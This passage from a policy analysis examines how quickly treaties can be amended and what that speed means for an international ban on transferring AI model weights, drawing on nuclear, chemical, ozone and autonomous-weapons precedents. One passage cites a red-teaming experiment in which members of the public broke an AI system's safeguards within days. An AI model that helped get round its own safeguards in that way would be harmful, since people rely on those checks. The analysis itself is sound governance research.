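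Review conferences usually need consensus too, and those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The parties have had more success with separate agreements. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote a model protocol giving its inspectors wider access, and more than 130 states have since brought a version of it into force. Each state made its own agreement with the agency, so the parties did not have to amend the NPT. But states could decline the extra inspections, and Iran, for example, has never ratified its version.

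### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty yet caps AI training, so governments would have to create one before adding a transfer ban to it. The closest recent example is the effort to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers.

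| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | After a report by a UN human rights expert, the parties agree to discuss the subject |
| 2014 to 2016 | Three informal meetings of experts |
| 2016 | The parties create a formal group of government experts |
| 2018 and 2019 | The group settles on 11 guiding principles |
| 2021 | The group meets for 20 days and adopts no substantive report |
| 2023 | The group agrees that nobody may use such weapons if they cannot comply with the laws of war |
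| November 2026 | The parties give the group two years to draw up an instrument |

Most of this comes from UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. The dates make the talks on lethal autonomous weapons look more continuous than they were. The first meeting lasted four days, and its chair could report only on what participants had discussed, according to UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The group's sessions listed in the timeline for 2017 to 2023 add up to 62 days, or about three months of full-time work.

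Disagreement between governments was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of meeting days. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding instrument by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Most of the convention's 128 parties favoured one before the November 2026 conference. But every decision needed consensus, and countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the text has the experts "elaborate" an instrument instead.

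The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the parties have not promised to adopt one. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, but that majority did not help much under a consensus rule.

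A protocol to this convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. The protocol on blinding lasers took just under three years from its adoption in October 1995 to take effect in July 1998. If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and it took equally long, it would take effect in the second half of 2031, about 18 years after they first agreed to discuss the subject. This assumes that the group finishes on time and that no party blocks the result.

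The same forum can work faster when the main military powers agree, as they did on the laser protocol. Its drafters completed the ban within about two years of starting formal preparations, before any army had used such lasers widely. An AI treaty would probably resemble the autonomous weapons case more closely, because the states with the most to give up would again be those whose consent matters most.

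### How far the record applies to two powers

An agreement led by the United States and China would not have to wait for 144 governments. Scher and colleagues propose a small council that could change the limits on training computation after their agreement took effect. The nearest precedents are the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines the START series, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons.

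| US agreement with Moscow | Signed | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol amending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 3 July 1974 | 24 May 1976 | 1.9 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 3.3 |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never | – |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 1.0 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 0.8 |

Only the first of these is an amendment. It cut the number of missile defence sites each side could have from two to one, which was easy to accept because neither side had built a second. The others were new treaties, but they went through the same kind of approval in both countries. START I was slow partly because the Soviet Union broke up a few months after signing it, leaving nuclear weapons in four countries.

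When both governments wanted an agreement, ratification took between about ten months and three and a half years, much faster than for most of the larger treaties. But with only two parties, either can block the treaty, and disagreements between them kept START II from taking effect.

The United States and China have also been slow to accept amendments to larger treaties. China accepted the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 and the United States in October 2022. If the amendment had needed both countries' acceptance, it would have taken six years to come into force instead of two. The amendment on nuclear material would have taken ten years under the same condition, because of the delay in Congress. Neither country has accepted the change to the IAEA's Board after 27 years. A treaty on weights could hardly take effect without these two countries, so lowering the number of ratifications required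 to 20 would not by itself bring it into force as quickly as the Kigali Amendment.

None of those amendments was urgent for either government. A ban on weight transfers after a serious AI incident might move much faster, and New START's ten months is probably a better guide to that case. If both governments supported a ban but didn't consider it urgent, one to three years from signature to entry into force seems reasonable. The record is less useful for estimating how long the negotiations before signature would take, because the six or seven years in the larger treaties involved well over a hundred governments.

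Relations between the two powers could also worsen after they had set up a procedure for changes. Under both START I and New START, a joint commission decided by consensus on questions about how to apply the treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, the New START commission last met in October 2021. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. After that, the commission could not have agreed on a new rule, however simple the procedure.

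A government that cannot get a treaty amended may withdraw instead, which is usually quicker. The NPT requires only three months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for an agreement limiting AI development, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Any party could leave such an agreement in less time than the fastest ratification in either table took.

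## What does delay in amending a treaty cost?

The harm from delay in amending a treaty is whatever becomes irreversible, or harder to control, between when governments recognise a gap in the treaty and when the amendment binds them. That period starts well before the parties adopt a text. The Kigali Amendment took effect 26 months after adoption, but its parties had already negotiated for seven years, so the full wait was more than nine years.

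Some of what happens while an amendment is delayed can be reversed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI later, and rates how easily each could be reversed. A state that refuses inspections can later agree to them, but chips that have spread to unrecorded owners are hard to recover. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of better training methods.

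The same range applies to weights. A developer can usually bring home a copy that it keeps on its own server abroad. If it has shared the weights with a few partners, Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop them from spreading, although proving that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Once the weights are published, they can't be recalled. The harm from delay therefore builds up unevenly. Two years of delay may do very little harm if nobody releases a dangerous model, but one upload can then do more harm than the rest of the delay combined.

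An amendment adopted now would come too late to take back some abilities that open-weight models already have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### How long closed models stay ahead

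When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer can still restrict who uses it. Those restrictions lose most of their value once an open-weight model can do the same. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities are available without safeguards.

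Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, which are harder to train for. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

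In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also measured a lag of four months on short cyber tasks, but nearly seven on simulated attacks against a whole network. Through most of 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months. Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months for general ability in early 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer one for October. The gap may be widening again for Chinese developers. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

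Seven months is a fair middle figure for the lag between closed and public models, and Finke assumes the United States has the same lead over China. Suppose governments adopt an amendment on the day a closed model shows a dangerous ability, and the amendment takes effect 26 months later. With a seven-month lag, the ability will have been public for 19 months by then. Public models will also have much of what closed models gained during those 19 months.

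The table gives the months of further progress by closed models that would also be public by the time the amendment took effect.

| Wait after adoption | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | None | None |
| 10 months, as for New START | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 26 months, as for Kigali | 22 | 19 | 17 |

The disagreement about the lag hardly matters if amending the treaty is slow, but if an amendment takes six months, the length of the lag determines whether the ability that alarmed governments is still private when the rule takes effect.

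At the current pace, AI capabilities advance considerably in 19 months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 22 points in 19 months, more than twice the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

All this assumes that the lag stays constant, but it may change. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Evaluators also tend to measure the lag when a new open model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had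 released better models.

The comparison also depends on developers continuing to publish their best models, which a company or its government could stop at any time. It does not measure harm. If none of the abilities that become public during a 26-month delay is dangerous, the delay does little harm, however many lags it spans.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

A treaty may already restrict transfers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation and need an amendment only to lower that threshold. Until the amendment takes effect, the old threshold still applies, but more models of the same ability fall below it as developers learn to train them with less computation.

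Suppose that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A model that needs C operations today will need C / g^T after T years. A developer who stays just under an unchanged threshold can then build what would have taken g^T times as much computation at the start:

> effective compute allowed after T years = threshold × g^T

Estimating g is hard. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and compares each model's score with its training compute. Its central estimate is 6, but the range runs from 1 to 50, depending largely on which family of Meta's Llama models it uses to estimate how much extra compute helps. The newest best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10, with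 an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

| g, per year | After half a year | After 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2, low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 3, the 2024 estimate | 1.7 | 11 |
| 6, Ho and colleagues | 2.4 | 52 |
| 10, Epoch AI's best guess | 3.2 | 158 |
| 50, high end of Epoch AI's range | 7.1 | 5,500 |

If g is 3, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 9 × 10^24 after 2.2 years, and a screen with a threshold of 10^24 would still catch it. If g is 10, the model would need about 6 × 10^23 and fall below the threshold. After half a year, the screen would catch the model in every row of the table.

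Ability rises roughly with the logarithm of computation, so the larger factors are less alarming than they sound. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year on their scale if compute stays fixed. Over 2.2 years that is about 0.65 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A factor of 52 therefore amounts to roughly one large step between models, which may or may not be an important one.

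A treaty might also change g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models get bigger: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, a cap on training would also lower g. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive, but points out that the experiments used tiny models and that the paper extrapolates from them over five orders of magnitude.

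Distillation has the opposite effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation would still be possible under a treaty that doesn't restrict hosted access. Developers who copy a known ability may therefore progress faster than the frontier does, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest serious estimate of that catch-up rate. Since the worry about transfers is mostly about who catches up, the upper half of the table deserves less weight here than in a forecast of the frontier.

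### The rush before a rule binds

While an amendment is pending, developers and governments that expect it to ban weight transfers have a reason to make them before the ban takes effect, and a long ratification gives them years to do so.

China's draft export controls gave companies some incentive to release models early, because they exempt models that are already public. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all had models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expected their next releases to pass the two-trillion limit. It did not report that any company had brought a release forward, however, and the promise of automatic licences made the incentive fairly weak. A treaty that banned publication outright would create a much stronger incentive to publish before the ban took effect.

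Private transfers would be harder to notice than a rush of publications. A developer could place copies with a foreign partner, or sell itself to one, a month before the deadline. States might also stockpile weights before the deadline. Barnett expects that some states would stockpile chips if they saw a ban on advanced AI development coming, and stockpiling weights would be much cheaper.

One remedy is to require registration immediately and decide about permission later, as China did. Registration does not stop a transfer, but it gives a government a record of where the copies went, which it will need if it wants them back. This works for sales and foreign deployments, but for public downloads it records little beyond the date.

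Governments could also make a standstill pledge, promising not to allow new transfers during ratification. The law of treaties already forbids a state that has signed a treaty from defeating the treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. A single open release might not break this rule, so an explicit pledge would be safer. The pledge would be a political promise, so it would not need a vote in parliament, and the US and Chinese governments have both shown that they can restrict their own developers within a day. It would still be only as durable as relations between the two governments. The pledge should expire if ratification stalls, because otherwise a treaty that never takes effect could restrict developers indefinitely.

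A third option is to set a cut-off date earlier than entry into force. The model amendment drafted above uses the date of adoption, so a company would gain nothing lasting from a private transfer made after that date. Drafters could move the date back further, to the day the parties agreed to negotiate, which would also cover the years of talks. They should not use the day any one state proposes an amendment, because a government could then disrupt a rival's releases just by submitting a text.

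A backdated rule can require a company to delete a copy, but many legal systems would not allow a government to punish a transfer that was lawful at the time. Deletion is also hard to prove, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. No cut-off date helps once thousands of people have downloaded a model. Of these remedies, only the standstill works for publication, and it has to start before the release.

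### When waiting is better

Delay has some value too. In January 2025 the US government chose 10^26 operations as its threshold for weights. If governments had adopted a treaty with that number the same month, and it had taken as long as the Kigali Amendment to enter into force, it would take effect in March 2027. By then they would have known for more than a year that the threshold was too high, since some of the best models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, probably fell below it. Waiting would have produced a better number, but it would also have had a drawback, because the evidence came from the release of models that a better rule would have covered, and anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking.

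Governments acting alone have often changed their minds quickly. In April 2025, US officials imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip "for the indefinite future". Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, and sales resumed in July. The National Law Review argues that US restrictions on AI take effect instantly and require a lawsuit to remove, but its own examples are mixed. A court blocked parts of an order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, but the government reversed the H20 rule without a lawsuit, and eased its letter about Fable and Mythos within weeks.

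Parties to a treaty cannot quickly undo a mistake except by withdrawing. If two thirds of them must ratify a numerical threshold, two thirds must usually ratify its replacement. Slow amendment is a reason to act early, but it also prolongs the harm from an early mistake.

Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that governments should act before the signals are clear because nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. This is persuasive for the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, which impose relatively little burden and let development continue. It is a weaker argument for fixing a threshold, because governments can't know what number to set without knowing where the danger begins.

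Waiting does not always bring clarity either. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether benchmark scores would reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. Their method usually took two to three months to detect the change, but it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the runs where nothing had changed. Governments may also wait for a better bargaining position. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer, so a government that waits for a sufficient lead has no set date to stop waiting.

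Suppose a premature ban costs developers and their customers $1 billion a month, and the release of a model that the ban would have stopped does $500 billion of damage. Waiting another month is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a release in that month is below 1 in 500. These figures are invented, and real ones would be contested, but the chance clearly changes over time. It is close to zero while even the best closed model lacks the dangerous ability, and it rises steeply over the months after one acquires it.

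As a rough rule, governments must adopt a ban early enough for it to enter into force before public models match the first closed model to show the ability. With a seven-month lag and a six-month procedure, they could wait until a closed model showed the ability and still have a month to agree on the text. If ratification took ten months, as it did for New START, they would have to adopt the ban three months before a closed model showed the ability, and if it took 26 months, as it did for Kigali, 19 months before. Waiting for evidence is therefore sensible only for a government that can act quickly once the evidence appears.

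If amendment is slow, the parties could adopt the duty not to transfer weights while no model is close to dangerous, and set a threshold only once tests justify one. They could also give the ban an end date, so that a bad threshold would lapse without another round of ratifications, though developers might spend the final year preparing to release everything at once. Finke recommends a fixed term for limits on AI training, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them.

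## Which amendment procedures could keep up with AI?

If public models trail closed ones by seven months, governments have about that long to change a transfer rule after a dangerous ability first appears. An amendment that each country must ratify would rarely take effect in time. Many treaties have a faster procedure that lets their parties change technical details without ratification. Most of these procedures still take a year or more, and they generally cover only the details of a rule that the parties have already ratified.

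### Changes without ratification

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a slow amendment procedure and a faster one. An ordinary amendment fails if any party votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. The faster procedure covers administrative or technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules, which list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. It does not cover the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at another's sites, so each state can still veto changes to the most intrusive checks.

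A party that wants to change a schedule writes to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days, counted from the same date, to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption, the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval. If even one party objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by two thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. The procedure takes 360 days if everyone uses the full time and nobody objects.

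The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals also allows a majority to bind the rest. Its parties can "adjust" how fast they phase out a chemical that the treaty already covers. They must receive the proposal six months before they meet, and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as this includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties are officially notified. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of one family of coolants, and the new dates became binding the following May. The parties have always reached consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to losing a vote. An adjustment cannot add a new family of chemicals, which is why hydrofluorocarbons needed the Kigali Amendment. A similar clause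 in an AI treaty could let the parties change a transfer threshold, but adding a transfer ban would still require an amendment.

Conventions of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, use tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment, and several amendments never took effect. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. If the amendment passes, a state that objected does not have to follow it. The process takes about two years. Governments get six months to study a proposal and at least a year to object after a committee adopts it, and the amendment takes effect six months later. An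 AI treaty could replace tonnage with computing power, which would probably give the United States alone a veto.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a suppliers' group of 42 states, avoids ratification because its lists of weapons and dual-use technology are not legally binding. Members agree on changes by consensus, usually at a meeting each December, and then write them into their own export laws. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group has struggled to agree on significant new controls, and Western governments blame Russia, which is a member, for blocking them. These governments have responded by adopting matching controls outside the group. In September 2024, for example, the United States began to require licences for quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, with an exemption for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. This works when the willing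 states make most of the goods. It would work less well for weights, since many of the best open models are published by companies in China, which is not a Wassenaar member.

Provisional application is the only one of these methods that could introduce an entirely new ban quickly. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states agree to apply a treaty before it enters into force, and the Kigali Amendment let any party apply its limits early. Unlike a standstill pledge, provisional application creates a legal duty, although a state can usually end it by announcing that it will not join the treaty. Governments have reason to be careful, because in 2014 arbitrators awarded more than $50 billion against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

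### The Novichok listing

On 4 March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In late June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), one of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later.

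The convention's schedules did not list any Novichoks. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1, which lists the most dangerous chemicals. In November Russia submitted a competing proposal covering five groups of chemicals. The Executive Council approved the first proposal by consensus in January 2019, although Arms Control Today reported that Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the council voted down Russia's proposal.

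The vote against Russia's proposal exposed a gap in the procedure. Article XV lets the council recommend adopting or rejecting a change, but the council had only failed to recommend adoption. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) argued that this was not a recommendation to reject, so OPCW staff had no right to start the 90-day period for objections. This was a reasonable point about the wording. A treaty on weights should specify what happens when its council cannot agree on any recommendation.

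Russia objected to the Western proposal in April, a few days before the deadline. Its foreign ministry called the text scientifically substandard and one of the listed chemicals "theoretical", according to Sanders-Zakre in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. The ministry suggested that the parties consider both proposals as a package. The four governments held talks over the summer, and in September Russia dropped one of its five groups, which made consensus possible, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the formal proceedings lasted a few seconds. This was the first change to Schedule 1 since the convention took effect in 1997.

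Most of the dates below come from the decisions reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The last two come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the attack to the Western proposal | 4 March to 16 October 2018 | 226 |
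| Evaluation and council recommendation | To 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection period, until Russia objected | To 10 April 2019 | 86 |
| Wait for the annual conference | To 27 November 2019 | 231 |
| Preparation of the official notice | To 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Fixed wait before entry into force | To 7 June 2020 | 180 |
| Total | | 826 |

The procedure itself took 600 days, 240 more than it would have taken without an objection. Russia could not veto the change, but it could delay it for longer than the lead that closed AI models have over public ones. Russia also got most of its own list adopted. In a dispute over weights, the most likely objector would be the government whose developer was about to release a model, and a 240-day delay would usually give the developer enough time to release it.

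Some of the other delays would be easy to shorten. The treaty did not require the 226 days that passed before the proposal, and a technical body with the power to propose changes could act sooner. The 180-day wait makes sense for chemicals, because governments may have to change their laws and companies may have to prepare declarations. Canada, one of the sponsors, lists the changes as taking effect for it on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date the OPCW gives for all parties. The wait could be shorter for model weights, because a developer needs much less time to stop sending a file.

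The delay also mattered less for chemicals than it would for weights. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so listing the Novichoks only added duties to declare them and accept inspections. A transfer ban that depends on a threshold has no such general ban to fall back on. Drafters could add one by forbidding parties to transfer any model they know has a listed dangerous ability, whatever its size. The threshold would then determine which models need testing, and a slow update would leave a smaller gap in coverage.

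### A council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a much faster procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of its technical body may immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days, after which it can continue only if both initial members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, approve it.

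Suppose that a new training method appears and the Director-General lowers the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on 1 March. The United States approves but China refuses, so the old limit returns on 31 March. This may do little damage at first for a cap on training, because a large training run takes weeks or months and the two governments can keep talking. But if the draft also had a transfer threshold, a developer could publish its weights within hours of the order's expiry, and the order would have delayed the release by a month.

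Beijing could claim the right to cancel the order on the first day, because the draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no clear exception for emergency orders. But the text doesn't stop the Director-General from reissuing the order when it expires after 30 days, and Beijing could not dismiss the Director-General without Washington's agreement. Before a crisis, drafters should settle whether the veto covers emergency orders and whether the Director-General can reissue them.

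The emergency power also permits both stricter and looser limits. An emergency power over transfers should permit only stricter ones, because nobody could recall a model released under a wrongly raised threshold.

Under this draft, a ban on transferring weights would require an amendment because it would create a new duty, and the technical body may change only definitions and methods. Once the council had added the ban, the technical body could adjust the ban's threshold as a technical change, if the amendment gave it that power.

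Amendments under the draft can also be quick, because they take effect as soon as the council reaches consensus. The council must send the text to all parties and explain it, but the draft sets no minimum period for comments and gives the other parties no vote. The United States and China could agree on a transfer ban that bound France the next day. The other parties can recommend changes at any time, but the council need not adopt them. The draft also invites every party to a review conference every three years. That interval is about five times as long as the lag between closed and public models, and Scher and colleagues accept that it may need to be shorter.

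### Loosening the rules and leaving the treaty

Rules also need a way to become less strict. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control "intrusion software", mainly to keep spyware from repressive governments. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered tools and information they used to find and report flaws. Because changes required consensus, the members did not narrow the wording until December 2017. The United States did not issue its own version of the controls until October 2021.

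Finke examined the exit terms of earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. The terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early, and none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke would judge a condition for relaxing limits on AI first by how accurately it tracks the risk, then by how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

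It is hard to judge accurately when a treaty's limits can be relaxed. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have acted too early. The record of AI-related incidents is weak evidence too. Stronger models might be dangerous even if there have been no incidents, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

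Better safeguards within a model would be a poor reason to relax a transfer ban, because a recipient can remove them. Defences outside the model are more relevant. For a model that can break into computer networks, the parties could check whether software makers have fixed the flaws it exploits and whether hospitals and power companies have installed the fixes. If so, the parties could clear that model for transfer without changing the threshold for other models.

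Who can block a relaxation also matters. If every relaxation needed consensus, Washington could keep Chinese open-weight developers restricted whatever the tests showed. If thresholds instead expired unless the council renewed them, Beijing could free those developers by refusing to renew. As a compromise, a stricter threshold could lapse after two years unless the technical body certified, without a council vote, that it was still finding dangerous models between the old threshold and the new one.

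Finke recommends a fixed term of five years for limits on AI training. If the parties had not agreed by then on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. That notice period is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months.

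Finke chose a short notice period so that members could keep up if a country outside the agreement built a large data centre. This reason applies much more to training than to transfers, because a country needs to train better models to keep up with a rival but doesn't need to give away the ones it has. A treaty could therefore release a departing party from the training limits after four months and from the transfer ban after 12 months. The longer notice would give everyone else more time to prepare for whatever the departing country's developers might publish.

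### Binding states without their consent

Fast amendment procedures can bind a government to rules it voted against or never voted on. The usual defense is that the state accepted the procedure when it ratified the treaty. This is fairly convincing when the parties change one number in an annex, but much less so when two governments add a new ban that applies to everyone else, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow.

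National courts may refuse to enforce decisions that a treaty's parties make after ratification. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce such decisions under the Montreal Protocol. It reasoned that treating them as binding domestic law would raise serious constitutional problems by giving lawmaking power to an international body. The US government would probably have to apply a new transfer threshold through its own export law, which it can do within a day, but only if the administration in office wants to.

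Opt-outs, as in the shipping conventions, protect state consent best. They suit shipping because a state that rejects a safety rule mainly exempts its own fleet. But a country that opts out of a rule on model weights can publish models for the whole world. The chemical weapons procedure fits weights better, because a state that objects to an amendment gets a full debate and a vote but no exemption.

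Expiry dates limit what a state can lose from a decision it opposed. A mistaken 30-day emergency order delays a developer by a month. Narrow delegation helps more with permanent changes. For instance, the parties could let the technical body move the threshold only between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, and by no more than a factor of ten a year. That yearly limit would be just enough to keep up if the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

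Parliaments can keep a role without ratifying every change. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to notify the Senate of proposals to add chemicals to the treaty's schedules. A treaty on model weights could also let developers challenge a restriction before an independent panel. The restriction should stay in place during the challenge, because a developer that won a temporary suspension could publish the weights before the panel ruled.

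### One change under three designs

Suppose a treaty bans transfers and requires screening for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP. On day 0, testers find that a closed model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can break into well-defended networks. The model also has too few parameters to meet the parameter test. The technical body immediately proposes lowering the computing threshold to 10^23 FLOP. Public models will probably match the closed one on about day 210.

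One option is to copy the timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Another is to apply the emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft to transfers as well. The third design in the table combines the two. It lets the Director-General tighten the threshold immediately for up to 120 days while a shortened version of the Convention's procedure runs. If a party objects, a special conference must vote by day 100 and can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority.

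| | Chemical weapons timetable | Emergency power of Scher and colleagues | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary threshold starts | Never | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Technical evaluation due | Day 60 | No deadline | Day 20 |
| Council decides | Day 90 | By day 30 | Day 30 |
| Objection period ends | Day 180 | No such period | Day 60 |
| Permanent, if nobody objects | Day 360 | By day 30 | Day 60 |
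| If Washington or Beijing objects | Day 600, as with the Novichoks | Old threshold returns on day 30 | Permanent on day 100, if two thirds agree |

The chemical weapons timetable is too slow even if every government supports the change. The other two designs are fast enough when both powers agree, and the combined design also lets the remaining parties object.

If Beijing objects and loses the vote on day 100, the combined design still binds it. If it gave notice to withdraw that day, it could let its developers publish on about day 220 under a four-month notice period, slightly after public models would probably have caught up anyway, or on day 465 under a 12-month period. But neither power is likely to join a treaty under which the other members can outvote it on its most valuable technology. If drafters gave both a veto at the conference, an objection would end the stricter threshold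 on day 120 at the latest. Software makers would then have four months to fix the flaws the model could exploit, compared with one month under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

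## Which transfers would a ban miss, and could violations be detected?

A ban on weight transfers can fail because of gaps in law (the treaty does not forbid an act), detection (nobody notices a forbidden act) or punishment (the other parties notice but have no useful response). The table applies these categories to the model amendment drafted above, which forbids parties from making, accepting or assisting transfers of covered weights.

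| Route around the ban | Main gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Law | The amendment exempts them, since nobody can recall them |
| New releases in non-party countries | Law | The developer's government has promised nothing |
| Staff who move abroad | Law | They take knowledge but no files |
| Distillation through hosted access | Law, then detection | No weights leave the provider, and customers can hide who they are |
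| Sale of a company | Detection | Buyers can conceal who controls them |
| Theft | Detection | The victim still has its file |
| Secret transfer by a party's own government | Detection and punishment | The violator controls access to the evidence |

### Routes that stay lawful

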